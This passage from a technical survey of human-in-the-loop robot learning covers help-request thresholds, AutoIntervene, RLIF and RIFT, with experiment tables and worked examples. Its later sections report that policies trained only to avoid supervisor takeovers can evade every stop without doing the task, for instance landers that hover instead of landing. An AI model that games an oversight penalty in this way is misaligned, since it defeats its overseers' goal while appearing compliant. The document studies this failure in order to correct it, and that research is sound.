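The policies could also ask for help after training. With a person available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each completed all 20 test episodes of the peg task and all 15 cable trials. SafeDAgger completed 17 of the 20 peg episodes, and LazyDAgger completed 11.

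### One person and three robots

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots on the peg task, using each of four methods in random order. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help, then steered the robot and returned to the game. Simultaneous requests formed a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants had no card game. They watched all three robots and stepped in when they saw fit. Each session lasted 350 timesteps.

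| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198.0 | – |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 |

The robots completed 80 per cent more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger. Participants had nothing to do in the HG-DAgger sessions except supervise, but they found it hard to keep track of three robots. In the peg experiment, which used a single robot, the HG-DAgger supervisor completed all 83 training episodes successfully, compared with 76 of 86 for ThriftyDAgger. A person who can give a robot full attention is still a better judge than the robot of when it needs help, but that advantage disappeared with only three robots to watch.

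The burden formula gives a similar ranking. If switching takes five timesteps per intervention, the burden per session is 7.9 × 5 + 179.4 = 219 for ThriftyDAgger, 251 for HG-DAgger and 345 for SafeDAgger. HG-DAgger's figure leaves out the time participants had to spend watching the robots. They were at the controls for an average of 533 seconds and had to watch for the other 260. With ThriftyDAgger, they were at the controls for 365 seconds and had another 260 for the card game.

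Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They were annoyed that SafeDAgger repeatedly requested help in very similar states. The ten participants were playing cards, so they can't represent professional operators working a full shift, but the gap in completed tasks is about twice the spread between participants.

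### The count under a budget

A budget makes the number of interventions a poor measure of skill. Suppose the robot in the quantile example trains further and halves its risk everywhere. Over its next 1,000 states, the ten highest risk values now lie between 0.31 and 0.45. If the threshold stayed at 0.60, the robot would not ask for help at all. But if the computer recalculates the threshold from these states, the threshold falls to 0.30 and the robot again asks for help ten times, because the user's budget has not changed.

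The number of requests can also change when the policy hasn't. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available, and a lower one in deployment than in training. A manager who saw only the number of requests might mistake either change for progress. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that thresholds control the intervention rate in robot-gated methods, and that the methods' effectiveness then depends on how accurate the underlying estimates are.

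On the peg task, the team calculated that novelty triggered switches at a rate of 1.15 per cent and risk at 0.79 per cent, both close to the budget of 1 per cent. The reported totals imply that the robot asked for help 84 times in the 5,847 steps it controlled during training, or 1.4 per cent, and 27 times in 1,696 steps afterwards, or 1.6 per cent. The finished policy was the best one, yet it asked slightly more often than the robot had during training. The budget may not fully explain this, because SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which had fixed thresholds, did not ask less often after training either.

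Cai and colleagues provide a clearer example from simulated driving. They compared ThriftyDAgger with their own method, AIM, which trains a network to predict where the expert would step in. The expert controlled 21 per cent of steps with ThriftyDAgger and 24 per cent with AIM. When the policies drove alone, ThriftyDAgger's reached the destination in 58 per cent of tests and AIM's in 82 per cent, a difference not reflected in the similar rates of expert control. The expert was a trained network, and people might have produced different figures.

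The same experiment shows that the budget does not limit human effort directly. Cai's group set ThriftyDAgger's quantiles to flag 5 per cent of states for novelty and 1 per cent for risk, but the expert controlled 21 per cent of steps, largely because each request could lead to many steps of expert control.

Setting the threshold as a quantile doesn't completely determine how often the robot asks for help. AIM also uses a quantile, but on a simple test road its requests stopped after 4,000 training steps, while ThriftyDAgger still requested help near the obstacles. AIM calculates its quantile over states stored throughout training. Difficult states from early in training probably keep the threshold high, so the improved policy rarely reaches it. How closely the number of requests follows the budget therefore depends on which states the algorithm includes in the quantile and how often it updates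 their scores.

Engineers who want the number of help requests to reflect the policy's skill can keep the test for asking fixed while the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) does this with a large pretrained model that estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot asks for help if estimated progress drops sharply, as when it lets go of an object, or stays flat for a long time, as when it keeps missing a grasp. The test doesn't depend on the policy's internal workings, and the team used the same settings for eight tasks and every round of training.

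On four real tasks, two rounds of training raised the average success rate from 49 per cent to 64 per cent with Reward-DAgger and to 53 per cent with ThriftyDAgger. Each figure comes from only 20 trials per task. Li and colleagues observed that ThriftyDAgger often asked for help during attempts that were going well, especially in the early rounds.

Each system's score is its return on human effort, the success rate with help available divided by 1 + h, where h is the share of episodes in which a person stepped in. A robot that always succeeds but needs help every time scores 0.5, and one that always succeeds alone scores 1. This score is more informative than the number of interventions because a robot can't raise it by asking for help less often and failing more, unless the help it gives up was rarely needed. Reward-DAgger's weakness is that it reacts only after progress has stopped or reversed,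 which may be too late if the robot has broken something.

### AutoIntervene

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) also automates the switches in both directions, for policies that plan many actions at a time. Its two-armed robot plans 100 actions, a little over three seconds of movement. Such a policy can smoothly continue a plan that no longer fits the situation, for instance by making a lifting motion after it has failed to grasp the object.

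AutoIntervene compares the current situation with a memory of the runs used to train the policy. It finds moments in the memory that look similar from all three cameras, then measures how much the robot's next 40 planned actions differ from those recorded at these moments. If the images or the actions match poorly on two checks in a row, the operator takes over. The policy keeps planning while the operator is in control, and takes back control once its plans match the memory again on two checks in a row.

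When the policy is acting, AutoIntervene searches only the next stretch of the most similar runs, so it can't confuse two stages of a task that look alike. After a person has intervened, it searches the whole memory, because the task may have moved to another stage.

AutoIntervene also uses quantiles as thresholds, but it computes them from six expert demonstrations that the policy hasn't trained on. It sets each threshold for asking at the worst 5 per cent of scores on these demonstrations, and uses a stricter 30 per cent for handing back. These percentages don't act as a budget, because how often the robot asks depends on how often it strays from the expert's behaviour. The number of requests can therefore fall as the policy improves.

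Tang and Zhi compared automatic switching with letting an operator choose when to take over and when to hand back control. Both versions used the same training method and kept the interventions from five successful runs per task in each round. The table shows averages over seven tasks, with 25 unassisted trials of each policy per task.

| Training data | Success rate | Extra time at the controls, per task |
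|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Manual switching, two rounds | 68.6% | 180 s |
| AutoIntervene, two rounds | 80.0% | 123 s |

AutoIntervene did better than manual switching on five tasks and slightly worse on two, transferring a wooden potato between hands and folding a towel. Tang and Zhi think operators hand back control too late, so their recordings include steps the policy could already handle. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by trimming the ends of the manual interventions. The times also leave out the minutes operators spent watching, which would add the most time to manual switching.

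In a separate test, the robot had to open a box. The team moved the box by five centimetres in ten runs and did not move it in ten others. AutoIntervene called the operator in all ten disturbed runs, returned control correctly each time, and never interrupted an undisturbed run. A version of LazyDAgger's rule called the operator in only four of the disturbed runs and never gave control back, because the policy and the operator continued to disagree. It also interrupted eight of the ten undisturbed runs. The test covered a single disturbance on one task and did not include ThriftyDAgger.

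Manual intervention can be a misleading measure of progress, as the operator times from the two training rounds show. With manual switching, average success rose from 31 to 46 per cent after the first round, but the operator's time at the controls rose from 78 seconds per task in the first round to 102 in the second. With AutoIntervene, success rose from 31 to 59 per cent after the first round, and the operator's time fell from 66 to 57 seconds.

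## Reinforcement learning from the moment of takeover

HG-DAgger trains a policy to copy a supervisor's corrections, even when they come too late. If a safety driver brakes just before a car would hit a parked lorry, the car learns to brake late instead of staying in its lane.

Luo and colleagues therefore based RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) on the timing of takeovers rather than on the corrections. The policy receives a penalty whenever a supervisor takes over, and it learns through reinforcement learning which earlier actions to avoid. It is hard to decide how far back from a takeover to assign blame, and methods before RLIF handled this in different ways.

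### Blame before RLIF

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and saw each action before it took effect. If the action was one the researchers had defined as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle in Pong close to the bottom of the screen, the person replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

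Saunders's group applied each penalty to a single action, so they used only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle.

They also found that the effect of a penalty can wear off. When they penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the program never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. Once the program had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it rarely received the penalty, and further training weakened what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

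A shortage of corrections was a problem here, as it later was for HG-DAgger. Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes in Pong took about four hours, but would have taken 110 days with a program that had already learned to avoid the zone.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person followed with a remote control and switched off the robot's autonomy if it hit an obstacle, strayed into the street or a driveway, or was about to do so. Engineers call this a disengagement, and already used the average distance between disengagements to measure the progress of self-driving vehicles. Kahn's group proposed training on disengagements too, arguing that a robot that learned to avoid them would also learn to do its task.

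Their neural network took a camera image and a series of planned steering commands, and predicted the probability of a disengagement after each command. The robot compared thousands of possible plans and chose one whose predicted probabilities had a low total. This let a disengagement count against any command in the plan that led to it.

The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. On pavements it had not seen before, the robot travelled 87.5 metres on average before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for a cloned policy. With a reinforcement learning method that used a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, it travelled only 2 metres, though Kahn and colleagues rebuilt that method without its original code and could not reproduce it exactly. RLIF later succeeded with almost the same reward, so the choice of algorithm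 and data also matters.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) applies a similar idea to robot arms. People tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. The method treats these interventions as an implicit reward and weights some examples more heavily than others when fitting the policy.

Spencer and colleagues also treated the absence of an intervention as approval, and they labelled a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 steps because their model car planned that far ahead, about three metres. They proved that, under conditions similar to DAgger's, a policy can learn to stay within the region a supervisor accepts even if the supervisor only presses an emergency stop. They also proved their objection to HG-DAgger, which is that a policy can copy recoveries perfectly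 and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

Their results with a physical model car were less one-sided. HG-DAgger learned to take a right turn without collisions from 223 steps of human driving, while Spencer's method needed 311. But HG-DAgger's steering was much jerkier, scoring 0.0217 on the team's measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for Spencer's method and 0.0114 for a human driver. The team attributed this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries.

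A fixed window also has to be the right length. Zhu's group found that marking the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad gave poor results when supervisors reacted late, probably because many of those steps were harmless.

### How RLIF assigns blame

RLIF doesn't need a window. It works as follows:

1. The policy runs while a supervisor watches, and the supervisor takes over when the policy does badly.
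2. The computer gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, including the supervisor's own.
3. It adds all the steps to the data from earlier rounds.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the whole collection, and the next round begins.

The reward in step 2 is called the intervention reward. The supervisor can steer for a few steps after intervening but doesn't have to.

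The algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, such as those of the supervisor or an older version of the policy. Luo's group used an existing algorithm, RLPD, unchanged. RLPD trains a policy and a critic together. The critic estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward expected after taking it, with later rewards discounted. The policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

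Suppose the car in the braking example acts for five steps before the driver brakes, the driver doesn't have to take over again, and the discount factor is 0.9. The critic learns in much the same way as ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate. Its target for each step is that step's reward plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the next step.

| Step | What the car does | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives straight | 0 | −0.66 |
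| 2 | Drives straight | 0 | −0.73 |
| 3 | Leaves its lane | 0 | −0.81 |
| 4 | Continues towards the lorry | 0 | −0.90 |
| 5 | Is about to hit the lorry | −1 | −1.00 |

If the algorithm updates every step once per pass, using the previous pass's estimates, only step 5 has a negative value after the first pass. Step 4's value is −0.90 after the second pass, and step 1's value becomes negative after the fifth.

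Step 5 has the lowest value, although the mistake came at step 3. The policy can still learn to avoid the mistake, because it learns by comparing the actions available in the same state rather than by comparing steps. By step 5, the driver will intervene whatever the car does, so every action has the same value, −1. At step 3, the car could have stayed in its lane. If the data include runs in which it did and nobody intervened, staying in the lane has a value of 0 and leaving it has a value of −0.81, so the policy learns to stay. Driving straight at steps 1 and 2 then no longer leads to a takeover, so the values of those steps also rise to 0.

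The algorithm can make this comparison only if the data contain both actions, or states similar enough for the critic to generalise. The supervisor's steps help even when clumsy, because they show what happens after actions the policy would not have taken. The data also include the driver's braking, but the policy will adopt it only if it leads to fewer takeovers than the alternatives.

Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which spreads the penalty much further back. If an operator takes over the peg task at the 30th command, the 29th command gets −1 and the first has a value of −0.75, compared with −0.05 for a factor of 0.9. So even if the operator reacts 27 commands late, the original mistake still has a value of −0.76. However, the delay means the algorithm needs more runs to distinguish the mistake from the harmless commands around it.

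In a small test, Luo's group used RLIF to find a route across a grid of 36 squares, with an artificial supervisor that flagged departures from the best route. Without receiving the real reward, the algorithm learned values that differed from the true ones but still found the correct path from start to finish. RLIF also keeps the data from every earlier takeover, which should make the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues observed less likely.

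### When the supervisor steps in

RLIF assumes that supervisors take over more often after bad actions than after good ones. To study this in simulation, Luo's group represented each supervisor's skill at the task by a policy, π_exp, and its judgement of actions by a separate reference value function, Q_ref. A supervisor could therefore be good at the task but bad at judging actions, or the reverse.

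In state s, where the robot's policy is π, the probability of an intervention is

β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

and 1 − β otherwise. The supervisor usually steps in if their own action would be better than the robot's by more than δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and β is 0.95. If the supervisor's action has a value of 0.80 and the robot's has a value of 0.70, the gap is 0.10 and the chance of a takeover is 95 per cent. If the robot's action has a value of 0.78, the chance is 5 per cent. In the experiments, the team used a relative gap instead, of about 3 per cent.

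This supervisor misses one bad action in 20 and interrupts one good action in 20. Even a perfect policy would be interrupted two or three times in 50 steps, so the intervention rate could never fall to zero.

Random errors like these do not change which action has the higher average reward. With β = 0.95, the average reward is −0.95 for a bad action and −0.05 for a good one. With β = 0.6, the averages are −0.6 and −0.4. The difference is smaller and the noise greater, so the algorithm would need roughly 100 times as many examples to tell the two actions apart with the same confidence. But more data will not help with consistent errors, such as when a supervisor never notices a certain kind of mistake.

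The threshold δ is how much the supervisor tolerates. Spencer's group varied a similar threshold in their driving simulator and found that a moderate setting worked best. A supervisor who stepped in too readily kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and one who hardly ever stepped in gave it too little to learn from.

Like HG-DAgger's gating function, the formula leaves out people's tendency to react to a whole stretch of poor progress.

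### The guarantee and its conditions

Luo and colleagues also derived a limit on how far an RLIF policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let V* be the value of the best policy on the real task, V_exp the value of the supervisor's own policy, and V_ref the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement. Let γ be the discount factor. Then

V* − V(RLIF) ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ).

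Here ε is the share of states in which the learned policy acts differently from the supervisor or from the reference policy, whichever is larger. The corresponding limit for DAgger is

V* − V(DAgger) ≤ V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε counts only differences from the supervisor.

Suppose the real reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so the best possible value is 10. Let V_ref be 9, V_exp be 7.5, δ be 0.2 and ε be 0.5 in both formulas. The last term in each is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1. The RLIF policy is at most (10 − 9) + 1 = 2 below the best possible value, and the DAgger policy is at most (10 − 7.5) + 1 = 3.5 below it. The RLIF limit is lower here because it depends on the better of the supervisor's skill and judgement, while the DAgger limit depends on skill alone.

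The proof makes several assumptions:

- The learned policy maximises the intervention reward exactly. Training only approximates this.
- The supervisor is right more often than not, so β is above 0.5.
- The supervisor's own policy would not be interrupted, and neither would the reference policy.
- The supervisor steps in under a wider rule than the one in the experiments. An intervention is also likely whenever the robot's action is more than δ worse than the reference policy's action, even if the supervisor could not have done better.

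Together, the last two assumptions exclude supervisors who are much better at judging than at acting, although RLIF seems most useful with such supervisors. Under the wider rule, a clumsy supervisor with excellent judgement would often interrupt their own actions, which the proof rules out. The proof also places V_exp and V_ref each within δε/(1 − γ) of the learned policy's value, so they can differ by at most 2δε/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the example.

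Luo's group derived the DAgger limit for a policy that maximises the intervention reward when the supervisor's judgement is no better than their skill. DAgger itself copies actions and uses no such reward, so the two formulas compare two kinds of supervisor rather than two algorithms. Both are also upper limits, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a better policy, though the team constructed a one-state example in which both limits are reached. The case for RLIF over imitation rests mainly on the experiments.

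### Good and bad supervisors

The main experiments used three simulated tasks: a robot hand that turns a pen to a target position, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The supervisors were programs of varying skill. On the walker and hopper tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and scores can go higher. On the pen task, 100 means success in every test. For comparison, the team ran versions in which the supervisor took over at random moments, so the timing carried no information about the policy's actions.

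| Task | Supervisor's level | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen | 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker | 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| Walker | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 |
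| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

RLIF's advantage was greatest with weak supervisors. With a supervisor at the 10 per cent level on the pen task, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger scored 29. With one at the 20 per cent level on the walker task, RLIF scored 103, about five times the supervisor's level, and HG-DAgger scored 12. When interventions were timed at random, RLIF's scores on these tasks fell to 28 and 19, so most of its success came from when the supervisor stepped in.

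With strong supervisors, timing sometimes made little difference. On the walker task with the best supervisor, RLIF scored 107 with random timing and 109 with informative timing, while HG-DAgger scored 113 with random timing. The policies must have learned from something other than the timing, most likely the supervisor's actions. With random timing, the policy's own steps sometimes come just before a takeover and are penalised, but the supervisor's steps never are. Reinforcement learning then favours acting like the supervisor, which amounts to imitation and works well only if the supervisor is good. Success with a skilled supervisor is therefore weak evidence that RLIF has learned from the supervisor's judgement.

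Imitating the supervisor can't explain every high score. For example, RLIF reached 104 on the hopper task with random intervention timing and a 40 per cent supervisor. One possible reason is that the training data started with recordings of expert programs, with 50 attempts each for the pen and hopper tasks and ten for the walker. The recorded steps had a reward of 0, so the algorithm could also learn to prefer them. But the recordings can't explain all of RLIF's success either, since behavioral cloning scored only 54 on the pen task, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper.

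The comparison with HG-DAgger also gave RLIF an advantage. For RLIF, the artificial supervisor used the reference value function to decide when to step in. For HG-DAgger, the supervisor stepped in when its own action differed from the policy's by more than a threshold. Under that rule, a weak supervisor would interrupt good actions merely because they differed from its own. Some of the gap between the methods may come from this difference in intervention rules.

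The reference value function was very good. For the walker task, the team derived it from a 110 per cent expert, even when the supervisor's own level was 20 per cent. When they tried weaker value functions with the 20 per cent supervisor, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 at the 60 per cent level and to 34 at the 10 per cent level. With the 110 per cent supervisor, it fell from 109 to 86 and 79 respectively. RLIF can produce a policy far better than its supervisor, but in these tests it needed a supervisor who recognised mistakes almost as well as an expert.

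Luo's group also recorded the intervention rate on the pen task, and it fell as the success rate rose. The two were linked because a competent judge decided when to intervene. If interventions had been timed at random, their rate would have stayed roughly the same however well the policy did.

### Tests with people

To test whether real people's timing is good enough, Luo and colleagues had an operator supervise the robot arm with the 3D mouse. After six rounds of training, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. The training took 20 minutes, including computation and robot resets. On the cloth task, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds.

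These tests are small. A policy that succeeds 86 per cent of the time would still complete 20 trials in a row about once in 20 tests. Each attempt lasted only five seconds, which made it easier for the operator to stay alert and for the algorithm to trace a takeover back to its cause.

People are not very consistent about when they step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over ten frames, or a third of a second, between viewings. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. In the peg task, the robot would carry out 33 of its 50 commands in that time.

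RLIF can average out some of this variation, but only with more data, which real robots collect slowly. Zhang and colleagues also tested RLIF on a robot plugging in a USB connector, and RLIF did poorly. They suspect that the operator could not see the connector well enough to intervene at the right moment. Their method models the variation in timing and, like several later methods, adds a reward for completing the task.

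RLIF does not need a supervisor who can steer well, but someone still has to watch the robot throughout. *UniIntervene++* (2026) criticizes human-in-the-loop methods in general for this, and proposes a program that learns when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as a last resort.

RLIF also depends on what supervisors object to. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) criticises RLIF for assuming a specific and highly informative way of intervening. The artificial judge in Luo's simulations would object to a robot that stood still, because standing still is worse than making progress. But a supervisor who stops the robot only to prevent damage would leave it alone, so it could avoid every penalty without doing the task.

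## When avoiding takeovers is not the same as doing the task

Lunar Lander is a simulated task in which a policy fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa trained policies for it under an artificial supervisor whose only rule was to stop the attempt if the lander was close to the ground and descending too fast. The supervisor could only make emergency stops, so it never showed the policy a better action.

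Policies trained with RLIF, whose only reward is a penalty for each intervention, learned to avoid being stopped by keeping away from the ground instead of landing. The supervisor was a rule that stopped the lander at combinations of height and speed that an expert never reached. Pronovost and colleagues chose these combinations by plotting the expert's flights, so the rule never stopped a good landing, but it also didn't stop a lander that never came down. Repeated training runs also produced quite different policies, because nothing in the reward favored one way of avoiding stops over another.

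### The policies that nobody interrupts

To compare policies, the team describes each one by its state-action visitation. This is a table of how much of its time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for slightly less. The entry for state s and action a is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t),

where γ is the discount factor. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1.

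Suppose a much simplified lander has only three policies, which divide their time as follows.

| Policy | High up, holding height | High up, descending | Near the ground, slow | Near the ground, fast | Lands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Land gently | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | Yes |
| Dive | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% | No |

Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor steps in when the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's intervention rate is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by its φ. If the supervisor stops only fast descents near the ground, the rate is 0 for hovering, 0 for landing and 0.10 for diving.

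A policy can also be a mixture of other policies. If the lander tosses a coin before each attempt to decide whether to hover or land gently, its values are halfway between those in the first two rows of the table. It lands half the time, and its intervention rate is still 0. If the three policies are drawn as the corners of a triangle, every mixture of them lies on an edge or inside. The intervention rate is 0 along the edge between hovering and landing, and it rises evenly to 0.10 at the diving corner. The policies with the lowest intervention rate therefore range from complete failure to complete success.

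In a real task, the possible tables form a solid with flat sides in many dimensions. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of a table's entries, so it is lowest at a corner, along an edge or across a flat side of the solid. Mathematicians call each of these a face, and Pronovost's group calls the one with the lowest rate the minimal-intervention face. This description is exact only if every possible policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, and a neural network can represent only some of them.

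More informative supervision shrinks the face. If the supervisor also stops the lander for hovering, the rates become 1.00 for hovering, 0 for landing and 0.10 for diving, and only the landing corner remains. A supervisor who stops every departure from one best policy always leaves a single point, while one who objects only to a single action in a single state leaves almost every policy. The team measures informativeness by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies on the face. If landing is worth 1 and hovering 0, the difference is 1 when the supervisor allows hovering and 0 when the supervisor stops it.

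An agent that avoids takeovers must also avoid some actions that the supervisor never stops directly. For example, a lander that falls very fast while still high up breaks no rule, but it may be unable to brake in time.

### Why randomness gives no direction

All policies on the face have the same intervention rate, so they all receive the same penalty for interventions. Which one the algorithm learns depends on whatever else it rewards. RLIF uses a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm, which adds a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choice of actions is.

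The bonus has the same effect as a penalty for departing from a policy that chooses every action equally often. More generally, Pronovost's group proves that once a policy has learned to avoid interventions, pulling it slightly towards any reference policy q amounts to rewarding each action by log q(a | s). The proof applies in the limit of a very weak pull and assumes that some policy can avoid interventions altogether. If q chooses equally among three actions, each action's reward is log(1/3) = −1.10. Because this reward favors no action over another, it is equivalent to a reward of zero.

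RLIF therefore appears to have no reward related to the task, only a preference for randomness. This may be why its landers stayed in the air. High up, almost any engine setting avoids a stop, but near the ground only a few do.

### RIFT: staying close to the prior policy

The team's remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the prior policy as the reference instead. This is the policy as it stands before training on interventions, typically one cloned from demonstrations. A cloned lander may crash often, but it has at least learned to head for the pad. RIFT looks for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

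J = Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))),

where π₀ is the prior policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and is 0 if they are the same. The weight ω sets how much a departure costs compared with an intervention.

Suppose a policy makes a single choice between landing, hovering and diving. The prior policy lands 60 per cent of the time, hovers 10 per cent and dives 30 per cent, and the supervisor stops every dive. The best policy multiplies each prior probability by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An entropy bonus works the same way, except that it starts from equal probabilities.

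| Policy | Land | Hover | Dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| RIFT, ω = 0.1 | 86% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| Entropy bonus, ω = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% |
| RIFT, ω = 10 | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| Entropy bonus, ω = 10 | 34% | 34% | 31% |

With the small weight, both methods eliminate diving. RIFT keeps landing six times as likely as hovering, as in the prior, while the entropy bonus makes them equally likely. With the large weight, the entropy bonus makes dives slightly more common than they were before training. The team proves that this can't happen with RIFT, whose best policy has a lower intervention rate than the prior unless the prior's rate was already as low as possible.

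That guarantee covers only interventions, so a hovering policy would also satisfy it. The team also derives a limit on the loss of task reward. If log π₀ differs from the true reward by at most ε for every action that remains available, RIFT's policy earns at most 2ε + log|A| less per step than the best policy that avoids interventions, where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions, log|A| is 1.10. If the true reward is always between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1 per step, so the limit adds no information. The team proves that no rule for choosing from the face is best for every task. If the face contains at least two policies with different visitation tables, any rule's choice is suboptimal for some true reward. The case for RIFT therefore depends on how useful prior policies are in practice.

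RIFT collects data in rounds and penalises stops as RLIF does. It then updates the policy with residual Q-learning, which uses the prior's action probabilities and so doesn't require the reward that would have produced the prior.

In the lander experiments, the team set ω to 0.001. With their approximation of the prior, this gave a penalty of 0.2 times the squared distance between the policy's action and the prior's. Engine settings run from −1 to 1. Moving one setting 0.5 away from the prior's adds a penalty of 0.05, and twenty such steps add up to about the same penalty as one stop. Results were nearly the best for values of ω spanning a factor of ten to a hundred.

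The stored data must also represent a stop correctly. Reinforcement learning programs often give no value to anything after an attempt ends, but RIFT estimates what the policy could have earned by continuing. If that estimate is 5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the training target for the stopped step is −1 + 0.99 × 5 = 3.95, rather than −1. Pronovost's group tried the usual treatment with no penalty for stops. The policy should have stayed as it was, but it learned to avoid stops because each one still meant losing all later reward, and its success rate collapsed.

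### Tests with artificial supervisors

The main tests used the lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. The artificial supervisor stopped an attempt when an action's expected total reward was more than B points below that of the best action. For the lander, B was 1, 3 or 5, and a successful landing needed 200 points. With B at 5, a policy can avoid every stop and still fail. If it loses 4 points on each step, it loses 200 points in 50 steps, ignoring discounting.

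RIFT did better than RLIF across these tasks, with several prior policies and levels of supervisor tolerance. The gap was largest when the supervisor was tolerant and the prior policy was good, as the theory predicts. On Half Cheetah, RLIF's robot bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster.

The team then made the lander's supervisor late or unreliable. The table shows how often the trained policies landed successfully without supervision.

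| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Stops 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| No errors | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of bad steps | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of bad steps | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good attempts | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between runs, with margins of error around 20 points in most rows, so its smaller rises and falls mean little. The collapse at a delay of 32 steps is much larger than those margins.

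A supervisor that misses 99 per cent of bad steps still has about a 40 per cent chance of stopping an attempt that contains 50 of them. Missed stops only make the average penalty smaller. False stops do more harm because they also end the attempt, so the policy never experiences the steps that would have followed. RIFT kept a clear advantage until the supervisor interrupted nearly every good attempt, at which point the two methods did equally well. Some of RIFT's stability probably comes from the prior policy, since a weak signal moves the policy only slightly from that starting point.

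Other tests used similar rules to the one about fast descents, but based on the lander's horizontal position or movement. Some RIFT policies still crashed, since these rules did not cover hitting the ground. In another set of tests, the team deliberately made the supervisor stop descents that the expert used. RIFT's landers then approached more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back for a second attempt after missing the first. So the pull towards the prior did not limit them to copying it.

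The team also tested RIFT in a case where it should fail. They trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention reward alone, so its only information about the task came from the supervisor's stops. This policy landed in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. If the prior policy chooses every action equally often, RIFT is the same as RLIF.

Pronovost and colleagues ran no experiments with human subjects because they wanted precise control over how the supervisor intervened. Their main artificial supervisor judges each action separately, whereas the people Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded reacted to stalled progress. This difference can affect which method seems best. Teegavarapu's group used artificial supervisors to rank six learning methods, which did not include RIFT. The ranking exactly matched the one they found with real people when the artificial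 supervisor reacted to stalled progress, but matched it less well when the supervisor judged single actions.

### When avoiding interventions is enough

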